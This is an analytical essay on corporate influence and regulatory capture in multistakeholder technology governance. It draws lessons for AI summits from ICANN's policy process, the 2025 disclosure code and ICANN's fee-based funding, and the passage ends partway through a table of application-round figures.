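# Corporate influence in multistakeholder technology governance and its lessons for AI summits

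## What multistakeholder governance is, and how capture differs from influence

In multistakeholder governance, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part in shaping rules or norms. Civil society here means non-profit groups, campaigners and associations outside government and business. The best-known examples come from the internet. ICANN, the non-profit corporation that coordinates the internet's domain names and addresses, involves all of these groups in making policy. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a United Nations forum, brings them together every year to talk. Since 2023, a series of government-hosted AI summits has brought together ministers, AI companies and researchers.

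All of these bodies face the same difficulty. The companies that build and run a technology usually know the most about it, so anyone who tries to govern it without them is likely to get things wrong. But those companies also have the most to gain or lose from the result, so including them creates a risk that the body ends up working for them, and it is hard to tell when that has happened.

### Where the word came from

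The International Labour Organization, founded in 1919, seats governments, employers and workers together. *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative* (Hofmann, 2020) describes multistakeholder bodies as a later variation on that model, typically with civil society groups in place of trade unions.

Nobody used the word "multistakeholder" when ICANN began in 1998, according to a keynote speech from the Internet Governance Project (2024), a group of academics who study these institutions. The usual word then was "privatization". "Multistakeholder" seems to have come from UN summits of the 1990s, which had started to admit civil society groups. The internet community adopted it between 2002 and 2005, during the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process in which many governments challenged ICANN's right to make policy and resented American control over it. ICANN's defenders needed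 a justification that would appeal to diplomats and campaigners, and the multistakeholder idea did. Hofmann gives a slightly kinder explanation, that the negotiators were stuck between public and private regulation of the internet and the idea offered them a middle ground.

During that process, the UN Secretary-General set up the Working Group on Internet Governance, with 40 members from governments, business and civil society, to clarify what was in dispute. The Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined "Internet governance" as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying the common principles, rules, procedures and programmes that shape the internet. It did not define multistakeholder governance as such.

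Those four words matter because the group gave governments and companies different roles. Governments were given public policymaking and oversight, while companies were given self-regulation, research, policy proposals and a part in drafting national laws. The group did recommend an "equal footing" for everyone, but in a new space for dialogue, the idea that became the IGF. On the harder question of who should oversee the internet's central resources, it proposed four rival models instead of recommending one. Two would have had companies and civil society advise a new government-led council. A third would have let them observe such a council while the private sector ran the technical side, and the fourth had no new oversight body.

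The 2005 definition specifies who is involved but not how much say each of them has. The keynote speaker complains that any organisation can now call itself multistakeholder by inviting lots of people, when the real question is "who decides?" The complaint is fair, and who decides differs a lot between ICANN, the IGF and the summits.

### ICANN, the IGF and the AI summits

ICANN has the most power of the three. It is a California non-profit corporation that governs through private contracts with registries, which run domain endings such as .org, and registrars, which sell names under those endings to the public. These contracts have force because the internet relies on a single master list of domain endings, called the root zone. Almost no one can reach an ending that is not on the list.

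Gross (2011), in *Civil society involvement in ICANN*, described the main parts of the organisation as they stood in August 2011:

| Part | Who takes part | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Sixteen voting members: eight from a nominating committee, six from three "supporting organisations", one from At-Large, and the chief executive | Takes the final decisions |
| GNSO (one of the supporting organisations) | Registries, registrars, commercial users and non-commercial users | Develops policy for generic endings such as .com |
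| Governmental Advisory Committee | Governments | Advises the board |
| At-Large | Individual internet users | Advises the board and picks one director |

Policy is supposed to move up through this structure. Hofmann counts at least 15 steps in the most formal version of the process, after which the board decides, on advice from ICANN's staff. Mueller (2009), in *ICANN, Inc.*, argued that this participation could take the place of accountability. People can hold an organisation to account by voting out its leaders, leaving for a competitor, appealing to an outside authority or speaking up. ICANN gave them many opportunities to speak up but very few of the other options. Mueller distinguished "making your views known" from "making your views count". That distinction still holds, although parts of the diagnosis are out of date because of later reforms, made before the United States gave up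 its supervisory role in October 2016.

The IGF, by contrast, makes no binding decisions. It has met every year since 2006, with preparatory meetings and a growing number of national and regional offshoots. Its participants do not agree on what would count as an outcome, and as of 2020 Hofmann knew of no study that had measured its impact. A company cannot win a ruling at the IGF, but it can affect which subjects come up and how people talk about them.

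The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with Geneva next in June 2027. Governments issue declarations at them, and companies have made voluntary commitments, but there are no contracts like ICANN's. The Internet Governance Project's speaker found global AI governance laughable because AI has no root zone, and so nothing that would force everyone involved to cooperate. This is slightly overstated, since governments that attend a summit can still pass laws at home. But a summit does depend on the goodwill of companies in a way that ICANN does not.

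### Why attendance became the measure

Hofmann's main argument is about why the multistakeholder idea is so popular. The model has kept spreading even though most case studies report disappointing results. One survey of partnerships for sustainable development found that most failed to develop new global norms, improve how existing rules worked in practice, or bring in many more marginalised groups.

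Hofmann treats multistakeholderism as a narrative with a problem and a hopeful ending. The problem is that global rules increasingly affect people who have no say in them. The narrative promises that those people will gain representation, that policymaking will become more democratic, and that the policies will be better. It persists despite a lot of unfavorable evidence because the larger hope behind it, that democracy can extend beyond national borders, is so attractive.

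Hofmann's chapter is an interpretation that draws on a review of other people's studies and long experience as a participant. Those studies mostly concern environmental policy, so they are weaker evidence about the internet and do not cover AI. Hofmann observes that supporters of multistakeholder bodies tend to judge them by their process, especially by who was there. This matters for capture because a large corporate delegation looks like success on that measure, and a body could be rated well for inclusion even if it gave companies everything they wanted.

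### Stigler's claim

The modern theory of capture comes from economics. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it is hard to find a serious discussion of capture since then that does not cite it.

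Stigler starts from the fact that the state can force people to do things and companies cannot. An industry that can borrow this power can ask for cash, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), or fixed prices. Limits on new competitors are often worth more than cash, because every newcomer would want a share of the cash. Stigler's example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. Voters could in theory stop such policies, but each voter loses only a little from any one of them and has little reason to study it, while the industry has a lot at stake and can organise.

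For evidence, Stigler looked at the weight limits that American states placed on trucks in the early 1930s. Limits were looser in states where farms had more trucks, where the average railway haul was longer, and where the roads were better. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in states' limits on four-wheel trucks. Stigler reasoned that farmers wanted heavy trucks, and that railways fought them hardest on short routes, where trucks were the stronger competitor.

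The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, cited by Carrigan and Coglianese, objects that a government with no interest in pleasing railways could have produced the same pattern. In a thinly populated state, freight trains have to travel further and heavy trucks endanger fewer people, so long hauls and loose limits would go together simply because of where people live.

An example in Stigler's article is better evidence than the statistics that follow it. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. It is hard to see how safety could explain the difference.

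### A stricter test

Carpenter and Moss (2014) argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that scholars and journalists very often infer that an industry captured its regulator just because the industry benefited from a rule. But nearly every policy benefits somebody, so the benefit alone does not show capture.

One of Carpenter and Moss's examples is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general. Olney advised a railway president not to try to abolish the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new railway regulator, because it would come to share the railways' point of view as it got older. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railways controlled the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one interested observer predicted they would.

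Their own definition has regulation moving consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims capture should therefore be able to show:

- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to prove it wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
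- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Benefit to the industry does not by itself prove capture, because it might come from a mistake, coincidence, gradual bureaucratic drift, or a good rule that happens to suit business. A motive is not enough either, since companies nearly always have one.

Suppose a summit is deciding whether AI companies should publish the full results of tests that check if their models could help someone develop biological weapons. The companies would prefer to give the results to a government institute in confidence, and the summit agrees. This outcome alone doesn't prove capture. Biosecurity experts with no ties to the industry might have given the same advice, because detailed results could help an attacker.

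In a different version of this case, the independent experts wanted a public summary without the dangerous details, and the host government's draft included one. Two companies then said they would stay away unless the host removed it, and the host did. The companies get the same result as before, but this time there is an account of the public interest, a move away from it, and an act by the companies that plausibly caused the move. This still isn't enough to show capture, which requires a pattern rather than a single decision.

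A governing body is captured when a group it oversees lastingly diverts it from the public interest to the group's own interest. Influence is much broader, because a company has it whenever it changes what a body does, including by making a good argument or pointing out a technical error that others had missed. If companies had no influence on a body, their participation would benefit neither them nor the body.

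The test is very hard to pass, because companies do not usually write down an intention to work against the public. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, and they doubt that even the Civil Aeronautics Board, probably the strongest American candidate, fully meets it. A standard this high could protect the companies that are best at hiding what they do. It is probably best to keep the standard and report partial results openly. Evidence of a shift that favours the industry may still be a good reason to change a body's rules, even if the record does not show who caused it.

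Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, companies reduce the good a regulator does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the arrangement were scrapped or completely replaced. They suspect that weak capture is fairly common and that people often respond as though it were strong.

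That response also appears in the debate about AI. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites Stigler in arguing that lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to general-purpose law, such as the law of contract and of liability for harm. One of the paper's reasons is that the largest technology companies would probably shape any special rules to suit themselves. They might well try, but Carpenter and Moss warn that industry can also cause the absence of rules. In "corrosive capture", companies get regulation weakened or removed, or persuade a regulator not to enforce it. This is the more likely danger for bodies like the AI summits, since a summit has no power to keep competitors out of a market. Any capture there would probably show up as vague promises, a lack of deadlines, or subjects that never reach the agenda.

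### Capture through information

Companies can also gain control through the information they supply. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how this happens when American agencies write rules. An agency must by law consider all the comments it receives, and nothing limits how many arrive or how long and technical they are. Well-funded groups can therefore keep sending letters, data, memoranda and appeals throughout the process. Groups with less money eventually cannot keep up with the reading and drop out. The overstretched agency then hears mostly from the remaining companies, which have outlasted the opposition without needing to persuade anyone.

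Wagner calls this information capture and blames it on "filter failure", meaning that the law gives nobody a reason to keep submissions short and clear. A company can also gain this kind of control by holding information that others lack. If only one company has the test results for an unreleased AI model, it chooses what everybody else learns about the model. In the wider sense, information capture means gaining control over decisions through the volume, complexity or exclusivity of the information one supplies.

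Wagner says that information capture can happen even when companies are not trying to manipulate anything and officials are determined to resist. Carpenter and Moss apply a stricter test and would not call that capture, because nobody intended it. The disagreement is partly about words, but it affects which remedies might work. Rules about company conduct might help if a company floods a process with information on purpose, but if the process rewards flooding, new rules for companies will do little until someone fixes the process.

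*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 American regulatory proposals and requests for information about AI, using language models to extract the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and more legal sources. The paper found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

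The study is a useful test of the theory, but it covers only part of it. It compares comments of equal length, so it does not measure the effect of sheer volume, which was a large part of Wagner's concern. It also excludes appended reports and private meetings, and a count of cited sources cannot capture what a company knows but has never published. The study does suggest that companies have no advantage in citations in the open part of the process, so anyone who suspects information capture in AI policy should probably look elsewhere.

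### Using the test on bodies without a statute

Testing for capture at ICANN, the IGF and the summits means establishing what the body decided, what the public interest was, and what the companies did. At the IGF, the relevant decisions are mostly about the programme, because it makes no others of much consequence.

The public interest is hard to identify. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests looking for it in the laws that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld, but these international bodies have no equivalent legislature. The nearest substitute is the purpose each body's founders stated. The American government's 1998 policy paper on ICANN, for example, required the new corporation to operate for the benefit of the internet community as a whole. The IGF has a mandate from the UN summit process, and the AI summits have their own declarations. These texts are often vague,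 and they may favour the industry if companies helped write them. It therefore makes sense to check them against what independent experts and affected groups were asking for at the time.

Evidence of what companies did has to come from drafts, comments, funding records and accounts of meetings. Much of this material is public for ICANN's policy process. Governments negotiate summit declarations largely in private, so it will often be impossible to say who got a sentence removed. Finding no sign of corporate influence is therefore weak evidence that a summit was independent.

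## Who takes part, and whom they speak for

The groups that write ICANN's policies are free to join and open to anyone, and ICANN publishes their transcripts, mailing lists and attendance records. The *ATRT2 GNSO PDP Evaluation Study* (2013), which the British consultancy InterConnect Communications wrote for ICANN's accountability review team, rated the process very highly for openness compared with those of other internet bodies. But participants need time to stay involved, sometimes for years, and people whose employers pay for that time have a large advantage.

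### How an open process comes to favour companies

The GNSO, the part of ICANN that develops policy for generic domain endings such as .com, usually starts with a report on a problem, which ICANN's staff write and the public comments on. If the GNSO's council decides to go ahead, it approves a charter for a working group and volunteers join. They talk on conference calls, often weekly, and argue by email until they can publish an initial report. After more public comments, they write a final report, which goes to the council and then to ICANN's board. InterConnect Communications counted 42 key steps in this process.

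One working group considered how people could recover a domain name after letting it expire. It took 720 days to get from its charter to its final report. Weekly calls over that time would come to about 100, on top of the drafts and emails.

Suppose two people join a group like this. One manages policy for a registry, and the calls are part of the job. The other runs a small charity's website and joins because the charity once lost its domain name. The charity worker takes part unpaid and may have to dial in late at night. After four months, the charity worker gets busy at work and misses several calls. By then the group has moved on to another part of the text, and catching up means reading weeks of transcripts. The charity worker starts skipping calls and eventually drops out.

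The registry's manager is still there when the group writes its final report. The manager has heard every argument, can explain why each sentence is there, and may have drafted some of them. A newcomer who objects at this stage is likely to hear that the group settled the question a year ago. Nobody excluded the charity worker, and the registry did nothing improper by paying someone to keep attending.

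InterConnect Communications' interviewees described much the same thing. One called the returns "extremely low and speculative" and the investment "huge", especially for people with a job. Others pointed out that participants in developing countries could lose their connection three to five times in an hour-long call. One interviewee said they would never let a member of their staff take part, because it would mean losing that person for 18 months.

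That last complaint shows that the process favours companies whose income depends on ICANN's rules, rather than companies in general. These are mainly registries, registrars and firms that work for trademark owners. A bakery with a website has as little reason as the charity to spend two years on domain policy. This fits Stigler's argument that people with a lot at stake organise while people who each lose a little do not.

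### What the attendance records show

InterConnect Communications examined the public records of nine GNSO policy processes that began between 2008 and 2012, and interviewed 30 people with first-hand experience of the process. About 100 people had joined only one working group, and fewer than 20 had joined two. A small number of people with "economic and other support" dominated the attendance records.

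This is good evidence that few people took part regularly and that most of those who did had backing, but weaker evidence that volunteers drop out. Someone who joined only one group may have attended every call and then had no interest in the next subject, since several of the nine processes dealt with narrow questions about transferring domain names between registrars. The study also counted people as members if they had joined a single call or sent a single email, as long as the final report acknowledged them, so its membership figures include both people who did most of the work and people who did almost none.

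"Economic and other support" is also a broad category, covering a registry's employee, a campaigner with a grant and an official funded by their government. Some working group chairs had asked for an analysis of whether particular stakeholder groups were over- or under-represented.

Participation was at least as uneven geographically as financially. About 70% of working group members came from North America, while Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and the Asia-Pacific region together accounted for about 13%. InterConnect Communications blamed language barriers and a Western style of discussion. These barriers might have kept a person in Nairobi away even if an employer was willing to pay, and it is hard to separate their effect from that of money in these data.

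The public can also comment on a working group's reports without joining it, which takes much less time. But comments from individuals, very common five years earlier, were rare by 2013, and organisations wrote most of the comments. This suggests that people without an organisation behind them had mostly stopped commenting. It doesn't show a corporate takeover either, because the organisations included groups representing individual users or non-commercial interests as well as companies and trade groups. ICANN had held 49 comment periods by September 2013, and the number of people actively involved had not grown in five years.

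Participants disagreed about whether the outcomes reflected the public interest and ICANN's accountability to everyone involved. Of those interviewed, 47% thought they did and 46% did not, which is effectively a tie with only 30 interviews. More disagreed (47%) than agreed (33%) that public comments were effective and meaningful to the final result.

None of these figures measures influence. Measuring it would require tracing who asked for each change between drafts of a policy. The study is also 13 years old, and the balance of the working groups may have changed since.

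### Comments that did not predict decisions

Posting the most in an open forum seems to have done people little good. For *Public Participation in ICANN*, Palfrey, Chen and colleagues at Harvard Law School's Berkman Center collected about 100,000 messages from ICANN's mailing lists and online forums, through mid-2003. They wanted to know who was posting and whether ICANN's board did what the posters asked.

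A small number of people, mostly not company representatives, wrote much of the discussion. On the main public forum, 1% of users wrote 35% of the content, and many of the heaviest posters spent much of their time insulting each other. On one open debate list, 19 users wrote just over half of the messages. The most frequent posters there had no particular position or title in common and had simply chosen to post far more often than everyone else.

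The researchers then compared comments with decisions. In 2000, ICANN considered 47 applications to run new domain endings. The proposal for .law had 158 comments in favour and one against, but failed an initial review of its technical and financial soundness. The company that won .biz had one comment in favour and four against. Most proposals attracted so few comments that it would have been strange for the board to follow them.

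A dispute from 2002 is more revealing because many more people commented. VeriSign, which ran .com and .net, wanted to offer a waiting list for registered domain names, so that the next person in line would get a name if its owner gave it up. Palfrey and colleagues set aside the most prolific 1% of posters and took a random sample of 252 comments from the rest. Of these, 205 opposed the plan and 23 supported it. The council that then represented the domain name community also recommended rejecting the plan, but the board backed VeriSign by 11 votes to 2.

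Companies also opposed VeriSign's plan. Some registrars stood to lose money from it and had encouraged their supporters to post objections. The board said it allowed the plan because it did not want to deny users a service that might benefit them. VeriSign clearly gained, but as Carpenter and Moss argue, a gain does not show capture. Counting comments cannot settle what the public interest was, especially when interested companies have organised some of the commenters.

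The study also found that 597 of the board's 723 resolutions had passed without a dissenting vote, and that only 10 of the 42 directors to date had ever voted against one. Most of the arguing had probably happened before the board met. Palfrey and colleagues thought the board relied more on its staff and on the supporting organisations, which develop ICANN's policies, than on the open forums. They also thought joining a supporting organisation was probably the most effective way to take part.

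The researchers found no reliable way to measure participation in the places where the industry's staff did most of their work, and called this the most glaring shortcoming of their report. The study therefore leaves those places out and covers the ones where ordinary users spoke. It shows that access to a forum is not the same as influence, but it can't show how much influence companies had.

It also complicates Wagner's theory of information capture, in which the side that sends the most material exhausts the others. In these forums, enthusiasts sent the most material, but the board could ignore it. Volume probably matters more when officials are legally required to read everything, as they are at American agencies.

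### Who sounds like whom

*Hegemonic practices in multistakeholder Internet governance* (van Klyton, Arrieta-Paredes and colleagues, 2023) examines whether powerful groups shape the way people talk at ICANN. It analyses 5.84 million words of transcripts from 2011 to 2020, taken from the council and nine of the groups in the GNSO, including registries, registrars, trademark interests and non-commercial users. A computer program compared the words with ready-made lists and scored each group on qualities such as satisfaction, certainty and blame.

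Van Klyton and colleagues expected dominant groups to benefit from three habits of speech: praising participation for its own sake, using technical expertise to keep awkward subjects out of the discussion, and describing existing arrangements as a success that nobody should disturb. They found signs of all three in the council's meetings. The registries' language matched the council's most closely, and only the registries and the council had positive scores for all three habits. The researchers concluded that the registries and internet service providers were crucial in shaping the council's debates.

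The similarity is interesting, but it doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Registries might sound like the council because they lead it, or because both discuss the same contracts in the same technical vocabulary. They might also be satisfied because the system already suits them, even if nothing they said shaped it. The list of words used to measure satisfaction includes "thanks" and "welcome", so a meeting with a polite chair could score highly even if the participants were unhappy.

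The statistics also have problems. The researchers built an index of "hegemony", meaning power that works through other people's consent, and looked for the kinds of language associated with it. But they built the index from the same sort of word scores they used to explain it, so some relationship was likely from the start. They had only 76 observations, and most of the effects they reported were significant only at the 10% level, which is weaker than the usual 5% standard. They also treated repeated key terms as a sign of quiet agenda control in one part of the analysis and as an obstacle to it in another. They acknowledge that their models cannot test causality.

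The paper is probably best read as a source of hypotheses. A stronger test would be to check whether particular phrases appeared in the registries' own meetings before they reached the council.

### First-timers at the IGF

Studies have found that over 60% of participants at each IGF meeting are there for the first time. This may be a good sign, because the forum meets in a different place each year and attracts many local people who could not afford to travel to meetings elsewhere.

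The high share of first-timers also means that most people in the room have no experience of how the IGF works. The regulars know each other and know how to propose a session that is likely to get onto the programme, on which an appointed committee advises. A company can easily gain this advantage by sending the same person every year, as can a foreign ministry or a well-funded campaign group. The share of first-timers does not show which of them make up the returning minority. Because the IGF adopts no binding text, attending regularly brings contacts and a say in what people discuss, whereas in a GNSO working group it can also bring the chance to draft a rule.

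### Companies are not the only candidates

Intergovernmental organisations, such as United Nations agencies, also have salaried lawyers and a lasting interest in domain policy. They want to stop others from using domain names that resemble their own names and acronyms. The largest working group that InterConnect Communications studied dealt with protecting these names and those of international non-governmental organisations. In one dispute, an advocate for domain owners alleged that intergovernmental organisations had captured an ICANN policy process.

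The charge deserves the same scrutiny as one against a company. These organisations had a motive and the means to attend, but that does not prove that they moved policy away from the public interest. The public benefits if fraudsters cannot pose as UN agencies and if owners of innocent domain names get a fair hearing before losing them. An advocate for domain owners is not a neutral judge of how to balance these interests. The usual definition of capture also fits awkwardly, because it concerns a group that the body oversees, and ICANN oversees UN agencies only loosely, as users of domain names. Still, the mechanism would be the same as for a registry, because paid representatives can outlast unpaid ones whether a company or a public body pays them.

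One person InterConnect Communications interviewed made a similar accusation against trademark interests, describing "brilliant capture" of the policy process. The interviewee complained that trademark interests presented their demands as the public interest and, if a working group rejected them, took them to governments or ICANN's staff instead. Other participants also worried that people would sit through the process and then lobby elsewhere for the result they wanted, a form of influence that would not show up in attendance records.

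### The exemption for lawyers' clients

Attendance records also don't always show who was paying the people who attended. The GNSO has long dealt with this through statements of interest, in which participants declare their employers, clients and other stakes in a policy. A consultant who argues for a rule may have a client who would profit from it, and the rest of the group needs to know that to judge the argument.

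The form asked participants whether they represented anyone and, if so, whom. Until recently, it also allowed an exception: "If professional ethical obligations prevent you from disclosing this information, please so state." A lawyer could therefore help write a policy on behalf of a client whom nobody else in the group could identify. Murphy (2025), covering the resulting dispute for the trade press in *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers*, reported that the exception was probably meant mainly for American lawyers in private practice.

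In 2023, a GNSO committee proposed new disclosure rules that kept the exception. The commercial and non-commercial users on the council voted for them unanimously, but the registries and registrars blocked them because the rules did not go far enough.

Few people may have used the exception. The committee checked 351 statements from two large working groups and reported that at most 0.03% of members relied on it. Murphy took this to mean one person, which would be about 0.3% of 351, so the committee probably misplaced a decimal point. Jorge Cancio, who represented Switzerland, argued in March 2024 that even ten such cases in a thousand would tarnish the whole system. Sam Demetriou, who chaired the registries' group, made the more basic point that in a multistakeholder model "you need to know who those stakeholders are".

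This seems right. But if only one or two people were using the exception, hidden clients of this kind cannot explain much of the industry's influence at ICANN. Still, the number includes only people who admitted they were withholding a name, so it would have missed anyone who had a client but claimed to represent nobody.

### The objection and the reply from lobbying law

In October 2024, ICANN (2024) published a draft code of conduct that removed the exception. Participants who could not disclose an interest would have to stay out of the work on that issue. ICANN's *Public Comment Summary Report* (2025) covers the 15 responses, most of which supported the draft, though many asked for more detail on enforcement. The main groups lined up as follows:

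| Group | Position on the draft |
|---|---|
| Registries and registrars | In favour; registrars worried that a chair might not enforce it, or might be the offender |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | Cautiously in favour |
| Non-commercial users | In favour, calling it "something we badly need" |
| At-Large, for individual users | Wanted more specific disclosures, covering the previous two years |
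| Business Constituency | Supported the aim but wanted exceptions for sensitive business information |
| Intellectual Property Constituency and International Trademark Association | Against |

The intellectual property lawyers objected that a lawyer may have a professional duty to keep a client's identity secret, and that the client loses its representative if ICANN bars that lawyer from speaking. The Intellectual Property Constituency regarded representation by a lawyer as a human right that ICANN had promised to respect. The trademark association added that lawyers have no duty to name their clients to ICANN because it is not a court.

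Another worry was that naming clients could reveal their business plans. Murphy gave the example of a lawyer working for Coca-Cola on the rules for new domain endings. Naming Coca-Cola in a public statement could alert Pepsi to a coming application for .coke.

Supporters replied that countries such as the United States already require lobbyists to make similar disclosures. The comparison with lobbyists is a good one, although the Intellectual Property Constituency rejected it. A lawyer who helps write rules for everybody acts much more like a lobbyist than like someone defending a client in a trial. The trademark association's own remark that ICANN is not a court tends to support the comparison, because the case for a lawyer's secrecy is strongest where a client faces a judgment. Under the draft, anybody could still hire a lawyer and keep that secret, as long as the lawyer did not influence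 the rules while the secret was kept.

One drawback of the rule is that a company with a genuine trade secret has to choose between protecting it and having a say, so ICANN may lose some useful advice. The rule also affects participants unevenly. A registry's employee reveals nothing new by naming the registry, but the rule changes a good deal for outside lawyers, who often represent the registries' opponents in policy disputes. The registries and registrars may have been sincere about transparency, but they were also backing a rule that would affect them little. The support of governments and non-commercial users is more persuasive, because neither had an obvious commercial reason to want the rule.

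ICANN's revised draft, published in May 2025, extended the ban beyond policy work to speaking at ICANN's public sessions and explained in much more detail what people should disclose. In a note on the changes, ICANN (2025) rejected requests for exceptions, saying it did not yet know enough to define them. It also declined to set dollar thresholds, since the code covers non-financial interests. The ICANN Business Constituency's *Comment on Updated ICANN Community Participant Code of Conduct Concerning SOIs* (2025) was much friendlier than its first response and commended ICANN for listening to feedback.

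### What the code requires

The central rule of the final code, which ICANN (2025) adopted on 14 September 2025, is that participants must disclose the interests that influence them. Anyone who cannot do so must not take part or speak on the issue concerned. The interests include jobs, clients, family ties, shareholdings above a trivial amount and unpaid representation. People who watch meetings or read the archives do not have to disclose anything until they speak, comment or join a group.

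The guidance attached to the code applies this to particular kinds of participant:

- Lawyers must name the client for whom they are speaking, and clients should not use confidentiality clauses to hide the relationship.
- Consultants must name the clients for whom they are working at ICANN, so that others can tell when one registry has several people in the same discussion.
- Trade associations must make available a list of the organisations they represent and information about their funding. If particular members are paying for the association's work on an issue, it should name them.
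- Researchers whose work at ICANN supports their research must disclose this, along with who funds the research.
- Officials who speak only for their government need to say only that. They do not have to reveal who has lobbied it.

The guidance also mentions that a registry might support participants from civil society, who are expected to disclose that support. A company that funded a few participants who seemed independent would gain more from them than from sending more of its own staff, and a simple count of seats would show greater diversity.

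The exemption for governments leaves a gap where some participants already suspected a problem. A company that loses an argument in a working group can take it to a friendly government, whose representative can then raise it through the Governmental Advisory Committee without mentioning the company. ICANN says national transparency laws may cover such lobbying. In some countries they do, but the protection depends on where the company chooses to lobby.

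Disclosure also doesn't limit how many people one organization can send. The code treats a variety of interests as a strength, and its guidance treats most conflicts as no longer a concern once people have declared them. A registry can send five people to a working group if all five disclose their connection to it. The charity worker from the earlier example would know who was in the majority but would still be outnumbered. Disclosure is mostly useful as evidence. Someone who later suspects capture can at least connect the people who proposed a change with the companies that wanted it, which is one of the hardest parts of Carpenter and Moss's test.

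### Enforcement in 2026

The penalties range from a warning to a ban on taking part in ICANN. Chairs of working groups and other bodies are mainly responsible for enforcing the code. They can record a warning or temporarily remove somebody from calls and mailing lists. The code does not specify who would impose a permanent ban. Complaints go first to the relevant chair. ICANN's Ombuds handles complaints of unfair treatment but has no power to investigate violations of the code.

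The code took effect in October 2025. By March 2026, staff were mentioning it at the start of at least some meetings, as the transcript of ICANN's *Joint Session* (2026) with the GNSO's council shows. The best evidence of what followed is ICANN's *Board Engagement with the Community* (2026), the transcript of an online session in May at which board members asked participants whether the code had made any difference.

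Alejandra Reynoso, from the body that develops policy for country domain endings such as .uk, called the code's impact "medium", then "medium to low" when asked to explain, apparently thinking of how much extra effort it had required. The body's working groups now ask at every session whether anybody's interests have changed, and all of their statements are complete and public. Claire Craig, speaking for At-Large, reported that most, but not all, of its meetings now include the same question. Craig had also heard second-hand that many members of working groups were not updating their statements, but nobody gave a figure.

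No one at the session reported that a chair had penalised anybody. This could mean that people are complying, that chairs are dealing with problems quietly, or that nobody is checking. The discussion gives some reason to suspect that nobody is checking. Craig argued that chairs should not have to act as investigators, and asked what would happen if the person in question was the chair. Several groups had raised the same problem in the 2024 consultation, and the final code did not solve it. Alan Greenberg, another participant, observed that chairs had acquired many such duties over the past decade, and that most chairs learned of them only after their appointment.

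Avri Doria, a consultant, pointed out that consultants are often looking for their next contract and may want to please a company that is thinking of hiring them, but can't reveal confidential interviews. Greg DiBiase, one of the board members leading the session, thought the code covered whom people represent and not whom they would like to represent, but promised to consider the question. Doria replied that the problem applied to every consultant, and to anyone who interviews for a job while working on ICANN policy. People in a small industry often move between its companies, so the prospect of a job, which no statement of interest would reveal, could affect their judgment as much as a current client does.

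More detailed rules on enforcement may follow. According to ICANN's *Call for Volunteers* to prepare for the May session, the registries' group had already drafted guidance for the whole community. The registries have pushed for strict disclosure since 2023 and probably know the problem well, but the chairs will have to enforce the rules on their representatives too.

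## How ICANN and the IGF are paid for

The registries and registrars that ICANN oversees also pay for nearly everything it does, including the staff who support its working groups. The IGF has no contracts that would let it charge fees, so its secretariat has relied on donations, mostly from governments.

### From the buyer of a domain name to ICANN

Suppose a bakery pays a registrar $15 a year for a name ending in .shop. The registrar passes part of the money to the registry that runs .shop and keeps the rest. Both companies owe ICANN a fee for the name, currently 25.8 cents for the registry and 20 cents for the registrar, according to ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). ICANN therefore receives about 46 cents, and the same amount each time the bakery renews the name for a year.

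Registries also pay about $25,750 a year for each domain ending they run, even if they sell few names. Registrars pay $4,000 a year for their accreditation and split a further $3.8 million charge among themselves.

These fees make up almost all of ICANN's income. Its budget for the year that began in July 2026 includes $165.1 million for ordinary operations. Registries and registrars of generic endings pay $162.0 million (98.1%) of this, according to BTW Media's *ICANN's Budget Dependence on Domain Names*. Meeting sponsorships and other small receipts come to only $0.2 million, so a company can't gain much financial influence over ICANN by sponsoring its meetings.

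BTW Media argues that this dependence gives ICANN incentives but does not prove that the companies control it. Paying fees does not make a registry a part-owner, and ICANN's bylaws do not allocate votes by the size of a company's payments. The dependence is more likely to affect ICANN's planning, because forecasts of domain sales determine whether ICANN can fill vacancies or start projects.

ICANN's income stopped growing in the year to June 2024. It responded by cutting jobs, freezing pay and sending fewer staff to its own meetings, according to its 2025–26 budget (ICANN, 2025). People then bought more domain names than ICANN had expected. By January 2026, Domain Incite reported, ICANN expected to take in $11.6 million more than it had budgeted for that year and had no plans to raise its fees in the next one.

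ICANN's staff therefore have a personal interest in a growing market, even if no company ever lobbies them. ICANN also earns the same 46 cents from a name used for phishing as from the bakery's. A rule that stopped fraudsters from registering thousands of names at once would help the public but cost ICANN money. It is impossible to tell from the budget figures whether ICANN has ever softened a rule for this reason, but the incentive is relevant when judging its decisions on fraud.

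### What ICANN gains from new domain endings

ICANN can also expand the market by allowing more domain endings. A company that wants to run one pays an application fee, and ICANN checks its plans before signing a contract. ICANN has held two large application rounds, and the fee rose from $185,000 in 2012 to $227,000 in 2026. *ICANN Is Opening the Door to New Domain Extensions* (webhosting.today, 2026) puts the full cost of applying and setting up at more than $350,000.

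| | 2012 round | 2026 round |
|---|---|---|
| Application fee | $185,000 | $227,000 |
| Applications | Roughly 1,900 | 1,610 confirmed in November 2026 |
| Income from application fees | $361 million, or $308 million after refunds | About $365 million at the full fee, before discounts and refunds |

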